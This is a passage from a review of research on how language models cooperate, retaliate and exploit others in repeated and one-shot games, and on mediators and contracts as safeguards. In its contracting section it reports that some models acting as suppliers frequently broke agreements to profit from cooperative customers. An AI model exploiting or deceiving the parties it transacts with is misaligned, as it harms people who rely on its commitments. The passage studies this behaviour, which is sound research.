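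Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, show that a cooperative model can be eliminated when relationships are short. They ran tournaments with 24 players, two for each of twelve strategies, and gave the more successful strategies more players in the next phase. In one tournament, each match had a 75% chance of ending after every round. GPT-4o mini cooperated in 95.7% of its decisions and had no players left by the third phase. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 2.2% and grew from 2 players to 16.

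Payne and Alloui-Cros describe GPT-4o mini's play there as unconditional cooperation, but the model did retaliate. When it had another move after a partner exploited it, it cooperated only 17% of the time. Most matches ended before it could move again. Watching a partner offers little protection when there will probably be no next round, so a player in this position has to refuse to help at the start or avoid partners who can't offer some guarantee.

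GPT-4o mini averaged 2.17 points per move, close to Gemini's 2.21. But GPT-4o mini played only in the early phases, before defectors had taken over, so the averages understate its disadvantage. When matches had only a 10% chance of ending after each round, the number of GPT-4o mini players grew from two to three.

Forgiving models can also survive when their partners mostly cooperate. In a tournament mostly among language models, Claude 3 Haiku cooperated 63% of the time after a partner had taken advantage of it, and its numbers grew from four players to five. All three language models cooperated in more than 92% of their moves, so Haiku had few defections to forgive.

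Models may also keep contributing to a group when contributing can no longer help. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), six players each started with 40 units and could put 0, 2 or 4 of them into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool fell short of 120, everyone might lose whatever they had left. Each of five models played with scripted partners who either never contributed, so the model couldn't reach the target, or gave enough to reach it without the model.

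None of the models made the best response, which was to contribute nothing, and two kept contributing even after the outcome was certain. The early contributions are understandable, because the models didn't know that their partners followed a script. But if a model gives 2 per round while its partners give nothing, after six rounds the pool can't reach 120 even if everyone then gives the maximum. The model has by then given up 12 units, and it will give up another 8 if it continues to the end.

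More capable models may exploit cooperative partners more than they are exploited themselves. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) tested models as customers and suppliers who made agreements and could then break them. The models retaliated in at least 89.5% of the games in which a partner's defection called for it. But as suppliers, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol earned more than a cooperative benchmark program by frequently defecting against a cooperative customer. Models in this role defected in up to 42% of games.

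A test of one model may be a poor guide to how its successor behaves. Affonso found that cooperation fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano but rose from 8.3% in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% in Gemini 3 Flash. Anyone who relies on a model to resist exploitation therefore has to retest it after each update.

### Protection through training, mediators and contracts

Developers can train models to reciprocate, but ordinary training on rewards may only make them greedy, as *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) found in several model families. Training with a method called Advantage Alignment instead taught models to cooperate with cooperators and punish defectors, and they withstood even opponents trained specifically to exploit them. These models still have to observe their partners, so this kind of training doesn't help when partners are strangers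 with no record.

A mediator can protect a player who knows nothing about the partner. Each player may let the mediator choose their move, and both know in advance how it will choose. In the donation game, it could cooperate if both players use it and defect if only one does. A player who uses the mediator then earns 2 if the partner also uses it and at least 0 otherwise.

A contract can require a player who defects against a cooperator to pay the cooperator. If the payment is 1, the defector's payoff falls from 3 to 2 and the cooperator's rises from −1 to 0. Cooperating then earns as much as defecting, whatever the partner does, and any larger payment makes cooperation the better choice.

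Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared these arrangements using six language models. Without them, all six models defected in one-shot games. Contracts and mediators produced the most cooperation, and repeated play was much less effective when partners changed.

Players have to trust the mediator, and someone has to enforce the contract. In *CoopEval*, contract payments were automatic, but the suppliers in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* could break their agreements and often did.
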